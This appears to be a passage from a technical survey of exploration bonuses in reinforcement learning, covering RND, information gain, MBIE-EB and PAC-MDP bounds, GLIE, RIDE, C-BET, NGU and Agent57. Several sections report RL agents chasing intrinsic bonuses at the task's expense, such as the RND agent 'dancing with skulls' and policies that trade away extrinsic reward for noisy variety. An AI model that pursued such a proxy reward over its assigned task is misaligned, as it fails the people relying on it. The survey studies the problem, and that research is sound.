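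One test of this explanation used a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had its own random list of 32 numbers as its observation. An agent moved at random from the centre and could return to its starting cell only when the episode restarted. With episodes of 200 steps, the RND bonus for the starting cell fell over a million steps of training. It rose when the episodes gradually became longer or when the environment never restarted.

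Hwang and colleagues also measured how forgetting affects reward. They used a bonus of 1/√n in a small environment with several connected rooms, and multiplied every visit count by a factor slightly below 1 at each iteration. This gives the bonus a floor. If the agent visits a place at every iteration and the factor is 0.999, the count levels off at 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000 and the bonus settles at about 0.03. The agent without forgetting reached an average reward of 0.6 within 10 million steps. The reward was lower with a factor of 0.9995 and almost zero with 0.999. The floor may not be the only reason, because forgetting also raises the bonus for places the agent has stopped visiting, which draws it back to them.

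Burda and colleagues noticed that their RND agent had another persistent habit, which they called "dancing with skulls". Once the agent had collected all the extrinsic rewards it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often stayed near dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that dangerous situations are hard to reach and so rare in the agent's experience, which makes the predictor ĝ less accurate there.

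The agent danced after collecting the rewards it already knew how to get, so the dancing probably took little away from that part of its score. It may still have kept the agent from looking for more rewards. Burda and colleagues noticed the dancing while watching the agent, and they do not measure how long it lasts or whether it would eventually fade.

### Information gain

Information gain separates what the agent has yet to learn from what nobody could predict. Suppose the agent watches a coin of unknown bias and at first considers every bias equally likely. The first flip reduces its uncertainty about the bias by 0.28 bits on average. If the coin is fair, the average reduction from the next flip after a large number n of flips is about 0.72/n bits. This is 0.007 bits after 100 flips and 0.00007 bits after 10,000, while the squared prediction error is still about 0.25. Caron and colleagues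 prove that information gain tends to zero under certain conditions on the agent's beliefs.

Schmidhuber's bonus for improvements in prediction behaves in much the same way. Once the agent predicts ½ for a fair coin, its error is 0.25 both before and after each update, so there is no improvement to reward. Hou and colleagues, who use a modern version of this bonus, point out that many methods eventually stop seeking out a noisy television but need so much data to recognise noise that it dominates their early exploration. A bonus that approaches zero may therefore still waste a large part of a training run.

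### Bonuses for varied behaviour and control

The entropy of the agent's actions depends only on its policy. An agent that chooses evenly among four actions earns 2 bits whether it is visiting a state for the first time or has visited it a million times.

Such a bonus changes the best policy even in the example with two levers, where A pays 1 and B pays 0. If the agent also receives λ times the entropy of its choice, with natural logarithms, it does best by pulling A with probability

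1/(1 + e^(−1/λ)).

At λ = 1 this is 73%, so the agent pulls the useless lever, B, about a quarter of the time. At λ = 0.1 it pulls B only about once in 22,000 steps. The loss never disappears, but a small λ makes it negligible here.

Empowerment is the mutual information between an action and the state that follows, or how much someone could learn about the action by seeing its result. If one button turns on a red lamp, another turns on a green lamp, and both always work, the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. It is still 1 bit after the agent has learned what the buttons do, so an empowerment bonus keeps giving the agent a reason to stay where it can control the lamps.

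### An alarm that may never ring

Even a bonus that fades can steer an agent towards useless variety. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, a paper of October 2026, examine a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The agent's first action permanently selects one of two modes:

- Inspecting tells the agent at once whether the alarm will ever ring. The display then stays off.
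- Playing gives no such answer but leaves the display on. The agent can then choose a digit by pressing a button, and a fair coin decides the digit's colour.

The agent knows from the start how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from the display. Display steps alternate with alarm steps, on which the agent observes, in both modes, whether the alarm is ringing.

Viteri and colleagues compare policies by the evidence they collect. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if someone with only A's records could generate records that look like B's. The imitation must be accurate whether or not the alarm ever rings, and no matter when it rings, although A may need more time to collect its records. By this standard, inspecting is better exploration than playing. Someone with an inspector's records can imitate a player's by copying the alarm observations and inventing the display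 with coin flips. Someone with only a player's records has to guess the answer that the inspector received, because however long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later or never ring. In the worst case, the guess is wrong at least half the time.

Viteri and colleagues then determined which policies earn the most from each bonus when there is no extrinsic reward. With a surprisal bonus, the best policies always skip inspection, for every discount factor below 1. A player earns 1 bit at every display step from the coin that decides the colour, while an inspector earns nothing there. A related bonus based on squared probabilities has the same best policies. An empowerment bonus also makes skipping inspection best, because the buttons of an active display give the agent 1 bit of control. Information gain, by contrast, makes inspection best for every discount factor below 1.

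The pseudo-count bonus fades, but it too can make skipping inspection the best choice. The machine has only four possible observations, with the numbers 0 to 3. In the density model that Viteri and colleagues use, an observation that the agent has already seen N times has a pseudo-count of N + 1, so its next appearance pays 1/√(N + 1). The total for N appearances of the same observation is

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N,

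which is about 2√N for large N. The payments tend to zero, but their sum grows without limit.

After inspecting, the agent sees almost nothing but zeros, so it collects about 2√H over H steps. Suppose that another agent plays and always presses the same button. About half of its observations are zeros from the silent alarm, and a quarter are of each colour. It therefore collects about

2√(H/2) + 2√(H/4) + 2√(H/4) ≈ 3.4√H.

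Over 10,000 steps, the inspector collects a total bonus of about 200 and the player about 337. Over a million steps, they collect about 2,000 and 3,410. Each agent's average bonus per step is about ten times smaller over the longer horizon, but the player's lead grows from about 137 to about 1,410. Viteri and colleagues prove that every optimal policy skips inspection if the horizon is at least 64 steps. Over an infinite horizon, neither the total nor the average can distinguish the policies, because every policy has an infinite total and an average of zero.

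A lead of this size could outweigh the reward for a task. Suppose knowing the inspector's answer would bring a single extrinsic reward of 1, and the bonus has a weight of λ = 0.01. Over 10,000 steps without discounting, the player's lead is worth about 1.4, so the agent would do better to play and give up the reward.

This is compatible with the earlier result that fading leads to coherence late in training. Late in the machine's life, the remaining bonuses are too small to matter much over any fixed number of steps. But the agent has to choose between inspecting and playing at the beginning, when it can still collect all the bonuses, and it can't reverse that choice.

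Viteri and colleagues analyse policies that maximise each bonus exactly, not the policies that a learning algorithm would find. They designed the machine to separate the bonuses. Their strict standard of exploration requires accurate imitation in every possible world, however unlikely. For bonuses that depend on beliefs, they assume a probability of one half that the alarm never rings, and they make each later ringing time half as likely as the one before. On these assumptions, a player who has heard nothing for ten alarm steps can put the probability of a later ring at about 0.1%. By then, the player has missed very little knowledge on average by skipping inspection, although the worst case is as bad as ever.

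Information gain favours inspecting over playing only if early gains count for more or the horizon is finite. Otherwise, every policy eventually gains 2 bits in total, so inspecting and playing tie. Viteri and colleagues prove that undiscounted information gain does reward every strict improvement in exploration if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a positive probability.

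Other measures of learning can fail even then. In a second example, four unknown bits describe the world, and all 16 combinations are equally likely. One action reveals all four bits at once, while another reveals three of them one at a time but never the fourth. Suppose the bonus is the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities for the 16 worlds. Revealing all four bits earns 1.875. Revealing three in turn earns 1 for each, or 3 in total without discounting, so the agent chooses to learn less. This bonus also drops to zero once there is nothing more to learn, but it is larger when beliefs change in several small steps than when the agent learns everything at once.

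## The view that a bonus must fade, but not too fast

An agent explores because there may be something better than what it already knows. Once it knows its environment completely, it has no reason to explore. On this view, a bonus should measure what the agent does not yet know and should vanish as its knowledge becomes complete. A bonus for anything else, such as the random pictures on the screen in the maze, measures the wrong thing. But the bonus must not fade too fast, because an agent that loses it while its estimates are still poor may settle for a bad policy.

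### Optimism and confidence intervals

Suppose an agent can pull several levers, and each pays a random amount between 0 and 1. The agent knows only the average payoff of each lever so far. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the average of n pulls lies within

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the lever's true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, this margin is 1.36/√n. If the average after 100 pulls is 0.6, the true mean probably lies between 0.46 and 0.74.

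The margin has the form of the count-based bonus, β/√n. An agent that adds it to each lever's average is judging the lever by the highest mean that is still plausible given the evidence. Researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty. When the agent pulls the lever with the highest sum, it either earns a lot or learns that the lever isn't good, which lowers the sum.

The size of the mistake has a simple limit. Let μ* be the mean of the best lever and μ the mean of the lever that the agent pulls, and suppose that both true means lie within their margins. The sum for the pulled lever is at least as high as the sum for the best lever, which is at least μ*. It is also at most μ + 2β/√n. Therefore

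μ* − μ ≤ 2β/√n.

With β = 1.36, the agent pulls a lever that is worse by 0.1 at most about 740 times. If the bonus were smaller, a run of bad luck could keep the agent from finding the best lever, and if it did not fade, the agent could keep pulling a bad one. β has to be larger for all the margins to hold throughout a long run, but it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the run's length.

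Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied this idea to environments with many states. In their algorithm MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus), the agent records the average reward R̂ for each action in each state and the frequency T̂ of each next state. It then takes the action with the highest value of

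Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s, a) max Q(s′, a′) + β/√n(s, a),

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and the maximum over the next actions a′. A bonus in a distant state raises the value of every action that leads towards it, so the agent plans routes to places it doesn't know well.

For rewards between 0 and 1, Strehl and Littman set

β = √(ln(2|S||A|m/δ)/2)/(1 − γ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and m is a limit on the visit count. The division by 1 − γ is necessary because a wrong estimate of where an action leads can cost a whole future return, which may be as large as 1/(1 − γ). With this β, they prove that Q never falls below the true value of the best policy, with probability at least 1 − δ/2.

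MBIE-EB stops using new data about a state and action after m visits, and the bonus stays at β/√m, so the algorithm technically has a lasting bonus. With 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and m = 100 million, β is about 37 and the bonus never falls below 0.0037. This minimum adds at most 0.037 to any return, while returns can be as high as 10. Strehl and Littman introduced the limit m mainly for their proof, and their agents did better in experiments when m was very large or infinite.

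### What a PAC-MDP guarantee covers

MBIE-EB is "probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes", or PAC-MDP. The designer chooses a tolerated loss ε and probability of failure δ. A step counts as a mistake if the expected return of the agent's current policy from the current state is more than ε below the best possible from that state. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes stays below a polynomial in |S|, |A|, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). The computation at each step must also stay below such a polynomial.

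In the proof for MBIE-EB, a state-action pair counts as "known" after m visits. The agent's policy can have a fair chance of soon reaching an unknown pair only a limited number of times before every pair the agent can reach is known. When the policy has no such chance, the agent's model is accurate almost everywhere it is likely to go, so its optimistic estimate of the return is close to what the policy will earn. That estimate is also at least as high as the best possible return, so the policy must be nearly optimal.

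Apart from constants and logarithms, the limit on the number of mistakes is

|S|²|A|/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶).

In the example above, with ε = 0.1, this comes to 40 trillion. The best lower limit known in 2008, |S||A|/(ε(1 − γ)), comes to 40,000. The theorem shows how the number of mistakes grows with the size of the problem, but it can't be used to predict the number for a particular task.

The guarantee also does not limit when the mistakes happen. An agent may behave well for a million steps, enter a new part of its environment and start making mistakes again. The guarantee does not require the agent to detect when it has found a good policy. Each comparison starts from the agent's current state, so an agent that has fallen into a trap makes no mistakes as long as it does the best it can there.

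### Greedy in the limit with infinite exploration

An older condition applies to random exploration instead of bonuses. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, studied SARSA, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from the actions the agent really takes next, including its random ones. They proved that its estimates and policy become optimal if the exploration has two properties:

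- The agent takes every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often.
- In the limit, the agent is greedy, which means that it takes the action with the highest estimated value.

The two conditions together are usually called "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. The theorem also requires a finite environment in which the agent can reach any state from any other, a separate stored estimate for each state-action pair, and suitable learning rates.

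An agent meets both conditions if it acts at random with probability c/n on its nth visit to a state, with c between 0 and 1. The probability tends to zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the random actions never stop. With c = 0.5, the agent takes about seven random actions on average in its first million visits to a state. With probability 0.5/n² instead, it would average only 0.82 random actions in that state over an infinite lifetime, and might never try some action again.

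Singh and colleagues give a small example of what happens if exploration does not fade. In one state, with γ = 0.9, one action has a value of 75.8 and another 74.9. If the agent explores on half of its steps, the values become 58.6 and 58.8. The second action is now better because the first leads to a state where a careless choice loses a lot of reward. Persistent exploration does, however, let an agent keep adapting.

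A bonus of β/√n with a fixed β does not meet the first condition. In the earlier example with known payoffs, the agent pulled lever B 25 times and then never again. A designer can make the agent return to B by multiplying both bonuses by √(ln t), where t is the number of steps so far. A lever's bonus then grows slowly while the agent is not pulling it. The agent would pull B about 330 times in the first million steps and would keep returning to it, but less and less often.

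### How fast a bonus can fade

Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, proved that a bonus can fade too fast to meet the PAC-MDP standard. For any algorithm whose bonus never exceeds β/nᵖ, with β constant and p greater than 1/2, there is an environment in which, with probability greater than 0.15, the algorithm falls short of the best policy by more than ε₀ on an unlimited number of steps. The loss ε₀ depends on β and p. PAC-MDP requires that an algorithm be able to keep its probability of failure below 15% in every environment, and no such algorithm can.

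The environment in the proof has two levers. The uncertain lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, and the agent has to learn these odds. The steady lever always gives a reward of 3/4 − ε₀. The agent knows this from the start, so the steady lever has no bonus.

The average payoff from n pulls of the uncertain lever typically differs from 3/4 by about 0.43/√n. A bonus of β/nᵖ shrinks faster than this, so after enough pulls, an ordinary run of bad luck lowers the average by more than the bonus adds, and the uncertain lever looks worse than the steady one. The agent then switches to the steady lever. Without new pulls of the uncertain lever, the agent's low estimate of it never changes, so the agent never switches back.

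With a bonus of 1/n, for example, the proof gives ε₀ = 0.047, so the steady lever pays 0.703. If the uncertain lever would pay out at most 14 times in its first 22 pulls, its average plus bonus would be at most 15/22, or 0.68, by the 22nd pull, so the agent must have switched by then. This has a 16% probability, and after switching the agent loses 0.047 per step.

The order in which one chooses the bonus and the environment matters. For p = 1, the loss in the proof is 3/(64β), so a bonus of 10/n would reduce it to about 0.005. A designer who knows the tolerated loss ε in advance can therefore make a 1/n bonus safe by raising β in proportion to 1/ε. In MBIE-EB, β only has to grow with the square root of the logarithm of 1/ε, because the bonus β/√n shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error it has to cover.

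### The weaker aim of matching a Bayesian agent

Kolter and Ng's own algorithm nevertheless uses a bonus that fades like 1/n. They compare their agent with an ideal Bayesian agent instead of with the best policy for the true environment. The Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each way the environment might work, updates these probabilities with every observation, and maximises its expected total reward over the next H steps. It explores only as far as it expects the knowledge to increase its reward within those H steps. Calculating its policy exactly is practically impossible except in very simple environments.

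The bonus in Kolter and Ng's algorithm is

2H²/(1 + n),

where n includes some imaginary visits that represent the agent's initial beliefs. One more observation changes the agent's predicted probabilities for the next state by at most 2/(1 + n) in total. After 99 visits, that is 2%. The benefit of one more observation therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, and a bonus of this form is enough to cover it. A bonus that guards against bad luck, by contrast, has to shrink no faster than 1/√n.

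With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm does almost as well as the Bayesian agent on all but a polynomial number of steps. The bound on that number grows with |S||A|H⁶/ε², compared with |S|²|A|H⁶/ε³ for typical PAC-MDP algorithms at the time. The two bounds measure different things, because the Bayesian agent is not itself PAC-MDP and may stop exploring before it has found the best policy.

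Kolter and Ng tested both bonuses on a chain of five states, where each action had the opposite of its intended effect 20% of the time. With the best β for each, the 1/n bonus earned more reward over 5,000 steps than MBIE-EB. The best β for the 1/n bonus was 2.5, far below the 72 that the theory requires at H = 6. Kolter and Ng did not intend this small test as a rigorous comparison. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) also argues that PAC-MDP methods explore for too long in practice, and relaxes the standard to obtain satisfactory behaviour sooner.

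The bonus may not need to fade gradually if the reward earned during learning doesn't matter. In policy identification, the agent explores, decides when to stop and then recommends a policy, and only that policy counts. Kone and Jamieson (2026), in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, cite earlier research showing that optimistic methods cannot be the most efficient for this purpose in every environment. In their algorithm, the agent looks for a plausible environment in which the policy it currently rates highest would not be best, then explores to rule that environment out.

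### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

When states rarely repeat, the agent needs something other than visit counts to measure what it doesn't know. Caron and colleagues argue that a bonus should measure only epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, and leave out aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment.

The expected information gain does this by subtraction:

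H[p(s′|s, a)] − average over θ of H[p(s′|s, a; θ)].

The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the next state. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the agent knew the parameters θ of its environment. For the first flip of the coin of unknown bias, the terms are 1 bit and 0.72 bits, and their difference is the 0.28 bits mentioned earlier.

An agent can estimate this difference by training several neural networks to predict the next state. If the networks all predict the same wide range of outcomes, the environment is noisy but the agent has little left to learn, so the bonus is small. If their predictions differ, the agent needs more data.

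To prove that information gain tends to zero, Caron and colleagues assume that the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus normally distributed noise. The agent starts with a prior over the function and the size of the noise, and data updates this to a posterior. If the posterior concentrates on the truth, meaning that the probability of any appreciable error tends to zero, the information gain from another observation also tends to zero.

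It follows that, as the data accumulate, the value function for the augmented reward converges to the one for the extrinsic reward. The value function is the expected return from each state under a given policy, so a policy can then no longer look better than another because of its bonus alone.

These results rest on two main assumptions. The first is that the agent's model is well specified, meaning that its prior gives positive probability to models arbitrarily close to the truth. The second is that the data distinguish the truth from the alternatives, so that the posterior concentrates on the truth.

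If an agent's model is misspecified, its information gain can fail to settle at zero. Suppose the agent is certain that a coin lands heads either 25% or 75% of the time, but the coin is fair. Heads and tails shift its beliefs by equal amounts in opposite directions, so whenever it has seen as many heads as tails, it is back to even odds between its two hypotheses, and the next flip gives it 0.19 bits of information. This keeps happening forever, though more and more rarely.

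The second assumption includes part of what exploration is supposed to achieve. A posterior can concentrate only if the agent collects enough informative data, and Caron and colleagues do not prove that their bonus makes the agent collect it.

Even when the bonus fades, it may take a very long time. For one standard type of model, Caron and colleagues give a rate of

n^(−1/(2 + d/α)),

where d is the number of dimensions of the states and actions together and α measures how smooth the unknown function is. With α = 2 and two dimensions, a tenfold reduction takes 1,000 times as much data. With ten dimensions, it takes ten million times as much.

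They also tested the bonus in a noisy version of Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must get out of a valley. Under random actions, the expected information gain fell towards zero, while the prediction error and total uncertainty levelled off at higher values. An agent that planned ahead with its learned model and received the information-gain bonus solved the task within 1,000 steps in 17 of 20 runs when the noise was the same everywhere, and in 18 of 20 when it varied. With total uncertainty as the bonus, the same agent succeeded in 10 and 8 runs, respectively. With uniform noise, an agent that received the information-gain bonus but did not plan ahead never succeeded within 1,000 steps.

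### Fading by itself or on a schedule

A designer can also make any bonus disappear by lowering its weight, λ, to zero over the course of training. This works even if the bonus itself never fades, as with prediction errors in front of a noisy television. By the earlier bound, the loss in a continuing task is at most λ(b_max − b_min)/(1 − γ). For bonuses between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a λ of 0.001 limits the loss to 0.1.

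The drawback is that such a schedule depends on the number of training steps and not on what the agent has learned. Suppose λ starts at 1 and halves every million steps. After ten million steps, it is just below 0.001, and the television no longer matters much. But if the agent then finds a new room, the bonus for exploring it is also about a thousandth of what it would have been at the start. A bonus of β/√n, with a fixed weight, would still have its full value there.

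Policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES) uses such a schedule. The agent keeps one set of estimates, Q, for the extrinsic return and another, Φ, for the total extra reward. It takes the action with the highest value of Q + ξΦ, and the designer lowers the weight ξ to zero during training. The extra reward never enters Q, so the agent ends up acting only on its estimates for the task, even if the extra reward was misleading. How good those estimates are depends on what the agent has seen before ξ reaches zero.

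### The danger of trying everything

The GLIE conditions require an agent to keep trying every action, and the guarantees above allow it to make mistakes. In some environments, one mistake is enough to destroy the agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that this problem is hard to avoid if the agent's guarantee is broad enough.

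An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its expected return approaches the best possible return from its current position, with probability 1, in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. These environments may have infinitely many states, and some events in them may be irreversible.

The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, that no sequence of actions leads to a value approaching the maximum, which would take almost perfect rewards forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption "No Heaven". Under it, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, there are no recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in the paper's term, "incapacitated",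 because it has lost even the ability to destroy itself.

The main step of the proof shows that the agent tries everything. Suppose a situation keeps recurring and the agent tries a certain course of action in it only five times. A second environment could be identical until the sixth try and give perfect rewards forever after it. The agent would observe the same things in both environments, so it would behave the same way and never make the sixth try. It would therefore keep missing perfect rewards in the second environment, which contradicts the guarantee because the guarantee covers that environment too.

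The same argument works for any finite number of tries, so the agent must repeat the course of action infinitely often. If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 tries is at most about 0.004%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar theorem for agents that are optimal only on average over time.

A fading bonus does not by itself protect an agent from this result. Cohen and colleagues discuss an agent called Inq, which explores with a probability that depends on its expected information gain. This probability tends to zero, but Inq still tries everything infinitely often. The random actions at rate c/n likewise become arbitrarily rare without ever ending.

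But the theorem doesn't apply to every agent with a fading bonus either. It covers agents with a guarantee for all computable environments, and MBIE-EB has a guarantee only for finite Markov decision processes. MBIE-EB may still enter a trap, because it is optimistic about unknown actions and the lasting damage doesn't count as a mistake under its PAC-MDP guarantee.

The argument doesn't apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of ½, while a second action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially thinks it 50% likely that this time never comes. With γ = 0.9 and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the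 action will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so a Bayesian agent stops exploring. This avoids the risk of further exploration, but the agent may miss the higher reward.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different solution, an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more, and the probability that it does so tends to zero over time. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor. Its safety while exploring depends on the mentor's judgement.

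## The view that exploration should not fade

Other researchers see the disappearance of a bonus as the problem. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding Episodic Visitation Discrepancy for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, call it "vanishing intrinsic rewards" and find it in both count-based and prediction-based bonuses. They argue that once the agent knows its surroundings, it has no incentive to keep exploring and may miss what it could still learn there. It then has to rely on random actions again.

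### Familiar places that still hold something new

A novelty bonus measures how familiar a place is, but an agent can know a place well without having found everything in it. This is the main objection to fading bonuses that Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) make in *Never Give Up*. Suppose a room has a hidden exit that the agent finds on one visit in 10,000 on average, and the agent receives a bonus of β/√n on its nth visit. By the thousandth visit the bonus has fallen to 3% of β, but there is still a 90% chance that the agent has not found the exit. A designer can make the bonus fade more slowly, but must then match the rate of fading to the speed of the learning algorithm.

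Neural networks also forget. An agent may learn the way to a distant room while the bonus there is high, then forget the way as it trains on other rooms. By then the bonus has faded, so the agent has no incentive to relearn it.

These objections are weaker against an algorithm such as MBIE-EB, which keeps a separate count for every action in every state. An action the agent has never tried therefore keeps its full bonus even in a familiar room, and the agent plans a route to it. An agent that learns from pixels has no such table of counts and usually changes its policy in small steps.

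The case for a lasting bonus is stronger if the environment changes or every episode takes place in a new level, because the agent then always has something it has not seen.

Critics of fading sometimes make their own bonuses fade. Yuan and colleagues' bonus compares the states of each episode with those of the previous one, so it does not vanish as the agent gains experience. But in their Atari experiments, they multiplied its weight by 0.99999 after every episode. At that rate, the weight falls to 37% of its initial value after 100,000 episodes and to 1% after 460,000.

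### RIDE and levels that never repeat

In a procedurally generated environment, a program builds a new level, such as a maze with a different layout, for every episode. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020) argue in *RIDE* that novelty is a poor guide for exploration there. Nearly everything earns the same bonus if the agent treats every new wall texture as a new state, but an agent that ignores such details soon finds most situations familiar.

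RIDE, short for "rewarding impact-driven exploration", instead rewards actions that change the agent's surroundings. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

b = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖/√m,

where φ(s) is a list of numbers with which a neural network describes s, and m is the number of visits to s′ in the current episode. The network learns φ by predicting the agent's actions and their results, so φ tends to leave out whatever the agent cannot influence. Dividing by √m makes it less profitable to go back and forth between the same two states.

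This bonus does not fade as the network's predictions improve, because φ(s) and φ(s′) describe two different states. Zhang and colleagues call this type of bonus asymptotically inconsistent, but Raileanu and Rocktäschel regard its persistence as an advantage. They never use rewards to train φ, because the agent could then increase its bonus simply by moving the descriptions of different states further apart.

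Raileanu and Rocktäschel measured the average bonus during training in a grid world with 12 rooms. The bonuses based on counts, prediction errors and RND fell to very low values early on. RIDE's bonus was still higher than the others after 100 million frames, and in the hardest tasks only the RIDE agent learned to reach the goal.

RIDE also rewards different things, so this does not prove that the other agents failed because their bonuses faded. In a task with seven rooms, RIDE's average bonus was 0.049 for opening a door, 0.018 for moving forward and 0.007 for turning. RND gave about 0.003 for each, so its bonus did little to favor opening doors.

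Raileanu and Rocktäschel trained agents without extrinsic reward in a ten-room maze. When the maze stayed the same, the RIDE agent reached the tenth room, the count and RND agents the ninth, and the prediction-error agent the sixth. When the maze changed in every episode, the RIDE agent still reached the tenth room, but the count agent got only to the fourth, the RND agent to the third, and the prediction-error agent to the second.

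### C-BET and random resets

*Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (Parisi, Dean and colleagues, 2021) needs a lasting bonus because its agent begins without a task. The agent first explores several environments with the bonus as its only reward, and later uses what it has learned to solve tasks in new ones. If the bonus vanished in the first phase, every policy would earn zero reward, so all would be optimal.

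Their method, change-based exploration transfer (C-BET), uses the bonus

b = 1/(N(s′) + N(c)),

where N(s′) counts visits to the new state and N(c) counts how often the agent has caused the same change c. Picking up a key is a rarer change than taking a step, so it pays more. To stop the bonus from vanishing, C-BET resets the counts from time to time.

If visit counts reset at the start of each episode, an agent whose only reward is the exploration bonus may never visit some states. In an example from Parisi and colleagues, every episode starts in state A, from which the agent can go to B or D. From B it can move back and forth between B and C, but it cannot leave D. If the bonus is 1/m, where m is the number of times the agent has visited the state in that episode, ten steps between B and C earn a total of 4.6, while ten steps in D earn 2.9. The agent therefore chooses B in every episode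 and never visits D.

C-BET instead resets the counts at random, with a probability of at most 1 − γ at each step. With γ = 0.99, resets are at least 100 steps apart on average. Counts can carry over between episodes, so an agent that has recently been to B and C expects a larger bonus from D.

When the agent receives a task, C-BET freezes the exploration policy's action scores, f. It adds new scores, g, which the agent learns from extrinsic reward alone, and converts the sums f + g into action probabilities. The agent mostly follows f at first, but g comes to dominate as the agent finds task rewards. In principle g can cancel any preference in f, so exploration affects where the task policy starts but not which policy is best. If f strongly favours the wrong actions, cancelling that preference may take a long time. For such cases Parisi and colleagues suggest letting the weight of f decay.

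### Never Give Up

The agent Never Give Up (NGU) combines a lasting bonus with a task policy that ignores it. The bonus depends partly on a memory, which NGU erases at the start of every episode. At each step, the agent calculates the bonus as follows:

1. A network converts the observation into a short description. Like φ in RIDE, the description tends to omit things beyond the agent's control.
2. The agent finds the k descriptions in its memory that are nearest to the new one.
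3. It calculates an episodic bonus, which is larger if these neighbours are less similar to the new description.
4. It multiplies the episodic bonus by a lifelong factor, which depends on how unusual the observation is compared with everything in training so far.
5. It adds the new description to the memory.

The similarity between two descriptions at a distance d is

K = 0.001/(d²/D + 0.001),

where D is a running average of the squared distance to the kth neighbour. Identical descriptions have a similarity of 1, and descriptions at a typical distance have a similarity of about 0.001. The sum of the k similarities takes the place of a visit count:

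episodic bonus = 1/(√(sum of K) + 0.001).

With k = 10, the bonus is about 10 if all ten neighbours are at a typical distance. It falls to about 1 if one of them is an exact match, and to about 0.3 if all ten are.

The lifelong factor is

1 + (e − μ)/σ,

where e is the RND error for the observation, and μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of these errors. NGU raises any value below 1 to 1 and lowers any value above 5 to 5. Suppose the agent enters a room for the first time in an episode and its episodic bonus is 10. If the room is familiar from earlier episodes, the factor is 1 and the total bonus is 10. If the agent has never seen anything like it, the total may be as high as 50.

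Because the factor never falls below 1, it can increase the episodic bonus but not remove it.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues accept that such a bonus affects what the agent learns. A policy that trains on it, they write, "will always be partially driven by it". NGU therefore trains a family of 32 policies, each with its own augmented reward:

r + λᵢb, for i = 0, 1, …, 31.

The weights run from λ₀ = 0 to λ₃₁ = 0.3, with most close to one end or the other. For example, λ₁₀ is about 0.01, λ₁₅ is 0.15 and λ₂₀ is about 0.29. One neural network represents all the policies and receives the index i as an input. During training, 256 copies of the agent play at the same time, each with a fixed weight. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues use the policy with λ₀ = 0 to measure performance.

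A lasting bonus need not corrupt the task policy, because that policy can give the bonus zero weight. Its objective is then the extrinsic return alone, so the best policy for that objective is the best policy for the task, however high the bonus floor is. The agent explores with separate policies, which can use different discount factors. NGU uses 0.997 for the task policy, to account for distant rewards, and 0.99 for the most exploratory one.

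Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, shows why the zero-weight policy matters. A version of NGU with only one policy, at λ = 0.3, scored −9.4, while the zero-weight policy of the full agent scored 19.6. A similar agent without any bonus scored 20.9.

The lasting bonus helped in Pitfall!, where the agent had to cross 14 rooms before it found its first reward. NGU visited 46 rooms per episode on average and scored 8,400, while agents with an RND bonus or no bonus scored no more than zero. A version of NGU with two policies, one with zero weight on the bonus, also failed to get a positive score. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues argue that a larger family of policies trains more efficiently because behaviour changes gradually from one policy to the next.

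A task policy with the right objective may still learn badly. In Beam Rider, the task policy, which gives the bonus zero weight, scored 68,700, compared with 111,100 for a similar agent without a bonus. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspect that the exploratory policies, which share its network, interfered with it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the most exploratory policy outscored the task policy. To score more than about 16,000 points, an agent has to reach the second level, which takes many actions that bring no immediate reward. The exploratory policy received a bonus along the way, but the task policy could learn only from points that came much later.

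### Agent57 and MEME

Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, made two main changes to NGU. They gave extrinsic and intrinsic returns separate networks, whose estimates the agent combines as

Q = Q(extrinsic) + λᵢQ(intrinsic).

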